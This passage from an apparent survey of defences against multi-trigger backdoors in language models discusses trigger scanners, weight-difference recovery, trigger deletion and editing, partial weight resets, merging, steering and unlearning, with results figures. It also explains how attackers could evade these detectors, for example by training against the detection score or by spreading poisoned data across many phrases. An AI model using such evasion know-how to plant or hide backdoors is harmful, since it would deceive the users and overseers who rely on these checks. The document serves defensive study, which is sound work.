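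The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger phrase activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the phrase but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond more precisely to the trigger, which would remove this advantage.

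The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples for the researchers' own models contained the trigger phrase (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed sentence). A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones may leak them far less readily. The last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. A phrase that switches the output to French would still produce different answers to different questions, so the similarity test could miss it. The Hacker News reports that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on proprietary models they reach only through a service.

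Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on a multi-phrase backdoor. They came close unintentionally when they first trained the code models with two date phrases, one for safe code and one for vulnerable code, but each output had only one phrase. Both phrases changed the models' behaviour, and with neither phrase present the models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. The researchers then removed the phrase for safe code from the training data.

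The scanner's design suggests that extra trigger phrases could make a backdoor either easier or harder to find. Each phrase adds strings that activate the backdoor, and the scanner needs to find only one of them. But if the attacker divides the same amount of poisoned data among more phrases, each phrase makes up a smaller share of the leaked texts, while their shared target output leaks as often as before. The scanner would then be more likely to discard the phrases or to rank part of the target output above them. It also examines only the largest group of texts, so it could detect the backdoor but miss phrases in other groups.

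Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a scanner that tries to reconstruct the target output instead of the trigger phrase. It detected 92.3% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 76.9% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 100% and 83.3% for their own scanner. Reconstructing the output works only when the output is fixed, but it has an advantage against multi-phrase backdoors, because there is only one output to find even if ten phrases trigger it.

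Scanning a model's output for memorised strings seems to become less useful as an attacker replaces one trigger phrase with many different wordings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger is any message that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor. They used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so this was not a full test of Microsoft's procedure.

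### Reading the phrase from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It compares the model's weights with those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model and looks for tokens that the difference affects unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference in one weight matrix, and x the vector that token k normally brings to that layer. The effect on the token is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x‖

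This number is misleading on its own because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings of all tokens by σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same number for pairs of clean models and converts each token's result into a standard score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a σ of 20 in the suspect model, and that the clean pairs average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a σ of 12, with a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, its z is 8. The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and returns the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

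For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned a token from the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model. In three cases, Khilar ran the method with and without the standard score, and it found the phrase in all three with the score and in none without it.

The method also worked against some attempts to hide the backdoor. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched during the poisoned training, the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. But it failed completely against two kinds of attacker who knew how it worked. One hid the backdoor from the layers that the method reads, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. The other trained the model against the detection score, and recovery fell to 0 of 2, without reducing attack success or clean accuracy. Even then, the phrase ranked first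 in at least one layer, so a method that returned one candidate per layer would have found it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

Khilar tested one phrase per model. Extra phrases should make a backdoor easier to detect, since each adds another token that might stand out. Finding all of the phrases would be harder, because the tokens that rank just below a recovered one are often variants of it, such as the same word with a capital letter. A defender could easily mistake a second phrase for a variant, or a variant for a second phrase.

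Model size is a more serious limit. Khilar's recovery results come from models with at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites a detector for backdoored add-on weights whose accuracy fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Khilar's recovery method also requires the base model and several clean fine-tunes.

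Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test of those weights. The proofs may not apply to backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data. For these, Khilar cites the opposite argument, that a defender can reconstruct any trigger condition simple enough for the model to learn from examples.

### Disabling a known phrase

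A defender who has found a trigger phrase can delete it from every prompt. Khilar compared this with editing the early layers so that they no longer respond to the recovered token. Across six backdoors, deleting the token reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on average, while the edit reduced it to 10%. Clean accuracy averaged 88% with deletion and 86% with the edit. The edit's one advantage is that copies of the model keep it, whereas everyone who runs the model has to set up deletion themselves.

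Deletion also extends easily to several phrases, because the defender only has to add them to a list. However, Khilar's test questions were all about capital cities, so answering them didn't require the word "ledger". An accounting firm would need it, and a multi-phrase backdoor designed to reach many users would use words that many of them need.

Editing may scale less well. In a test on 17 models with one phrase each, editing out the top-ranked token left an average attack success rate of 14% and a clean accuracy of 82%. Editing out the top three tokens raised the attack success rate to 30% and lowered clean accuracy to 61%. Some of the damage presumably came from editing tokens unrelated to the phrase, which would be less of a problem if the extra tokens came from real triggers. A more cautious version that considered five tokens largely avoided this damage, with an attack success rate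 of 4% and a clean accuracy of 87%.

### Removing phrases that nobody has found

Defenders often don't know the trigger phrase, so they can't simply delete it. They can instead train the model further on clean data, but one pass left the attack success rate of Khilar's models at 99%. As in the toy classifier, clean examples without the phrase do little to weaken its effect. Hubinger and colleagues found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove their backdoors, and that training the model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. A backdoor can still fade when clean training changes weights it shares with other tasks, as happened to the voice backdoor in Whisper.

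Sivapiromrat and colleagues therefore reset part of the model to its original weights before retraining it on clean data. They found the reset crucial, because models retrained without it did not recover properly. They tested the method on the Llama model with three similar phrases, including "James Bond". The last column shows how much of the gap between the poisoned model and a fully retrained one each option closed.

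| Weights reset and retrained | Share of all weights | Attack success rate | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% | 0% |
| Embedding table | 12.26% | 86.61% | 5% |
| MLP layers 7–27 | 49.35% | 49.25% | 61% |
| MLP layers 0–20 | 49.35% | 34.46% | 82% |
| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% | 94% |
| All MLP layers and embedding table | 78.06% | 22.97% | 99% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% | 100% |

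The 26.81% rate is only about four points above the rate for a fully retrained model, so most of these successes are probably ordinary misclassifications rather than effects of a remaining backdoor.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model stores the backdoor mainly in its MLP layers, and that the early ones matter most. The evidence for the early layers is weaker than it seems, because the two partial resets both cover layers 7 to 20 and differ only in whether they also include the first seven layers or the last seven.

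The embedding table had changed more than any other part of the model during poisoning, yet resetting it hardly helped, so a large change in the weights is a poor guide to what makes the backdoor work. Similarly, when Khilar restored all the weights that the detection method reads, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method therefore detects a trace of the training rather than the mechanism of the backdoor. Defenders also can't assume that resetting the MLP layers will always work, because Yang and colleagues put their backdoor entirely in the embeddings of the trigger words, which this reset would not change.

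With this method, the defender doesn't need to know any of the phrases or how many there are, so the number of phrases should matter little. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because it included no model with one phrase or with several unrelated ones. The remedy also requires the original weights and a clean copy of the training data. Someone who has both could train a new model from scratch on that data, and the remedy would save them from retraining only about a third of the weights.

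Lethe, a defence by Chen, Sun and colleagues, instead merges the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset. It also adds harmless, relevant text to the prompt to draw attention away from the trigger. In the toy classifier, merging means averaging the two models' numbers. A phrase with the number 10 in the poisoned model and 0 in the clean one gets 5 in an equal mixture, which no longer outweighs a review that scores −6. Every phrase's number shrinks by the same factor, so ten phrases would be no harder to weaken than one. Lethe's reported results concern combinations of triggers, so they don't establish whether this holds in a real model.

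### Steering against the backdoor

A defender could also try to suppress the trigger phrases' effects. If all of a model's phrases produce the same signal, blocking that signal would disable them all, including any the defender has not found.

Khilar tried a version of this on the backdoor that makes the model agree with users. Subtracting a general tendency to agree from the weights cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3%, but clean accuracy fell from 87% to 67%. Subtracting half as much left attack success at 55% and clean accuracy at 82%. The defender also has to know what the backdoor does before choosing what to subtract.

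In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues looked for a direction that would work without this knowledge. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which individuals publish after removing the models' tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name. The weights of an abliterated model differ from the original's for a legitimate reason, so a difference alone does not show that someone added a backdoor.

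Harabor and colleagues tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to switch off the backdoors by steering the models' hidden states along a direction from earlier work at Anthropic, which had found that simple probes on those states could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The direction is calculated from six general questions, without knowledge of the trigger. It worked no better than random directions. No single shift disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction calculated from the trigger phrase worked better, but a defender who knows the phrase has easier options.

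They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A defence can therefore seem harmless if it is only tested this way.

Phrases in one model may still share a common signal despite this negative result. Harabor and colleagues compared backdoors in different models, and each model could have its own common signal that points in a different direction. The six questions may also have produced a direction that is good for detection but useless for control, like some of the features that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon.

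### Whether removing one phrase removes others

The earlier formula splits a backdoor with several trigger phrases into a part Rᵢ that recognises each phrase i and a shared part S that turns a common signal into the target output. Training a model to ignore one known phrase could change either part. If the model stops recognising that phrase, the other phrases still work, but if it stops acting on the common signal, they all fail. Because the training data contain only the known phrase, they don't favour either change.

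*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports that removing the German phrase also disabled the French one. This is the most direct evidence that the phrases don't have separate lookup entries, since the French one should otherwise have kept working. The removal must have affected something that both phrases use, perhaps a step that changes the language of the output.

The effect did not spread between the French phrase and those for fixed sentences, which fits the idea that phrases share a mechanism when their target outputs use the same ability. If so, phrases with exactly the same target output should be the most likely to fail together. The experiment couldn't test this because each of its eight phrases had a different target output.

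Training a model to stop responding to one trigger phrase may also disable others that the defender doesn't know about, but not reliably. If the training only stopped the model from recognising that phrase, the others still work, and the defender can no longer use the known phrase to detect the backdoor. The defender can tell which happened by testing a second phrase before and after the training, but only if they have found one.

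Iwahana and colleagues try to cause the spread deliberately. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known phrase in the suspect model and uses it to remove the unknown one. This can work only if the two backdoors share a mechanism. They measured a similarity of at least 0.8 between the internal shifts of two triggers, which is some evidence that backdoors do share one.

Even a similarity that high may leave a good deal of the backdoor intact. Suppose that a defence removes exactly the direction of the dummy's shift, and that the attacker's shift has a similarity c with it. The fraction of the attacker's shift that remains, measured by length, is

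√(1 − c²)

At a similarity of 0.95 this is 31%, and at 0.8 it is 60%. Training can remove more than a single direction, so the formula doesn't predict how well the defence works, but it shows that a similarity of 0.8 is further from complete overlap than it sounds. The defender also has to choose a target output for the dummy. The evidence of sharing comes from triggers with the same target, and the results for fixed sentences suggest that a dummy with the wrong target might leave the attacker's backdoor in place.

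If all the attacker's phrases share a mechanism, one dummy could disable ten phrases as easily as one. This would reverse the disadvantage a defender faces when searching for phrases individually. Pruning provides some support for this idea. Li and colleagues used strings other than the attacker's phrases to choose which neurons to weaken, and the attacker's phrases largely stopped working too.

Planting more triggers does not always help the defender. The defence in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* plants harmless triggers and trains the model to ignore them, but planting six made the model more sensitive to the attacker's trigger as well. The similarity between triggers that lets a defence work against an unknown phrase can therefore also strengthen that phrase's effect.
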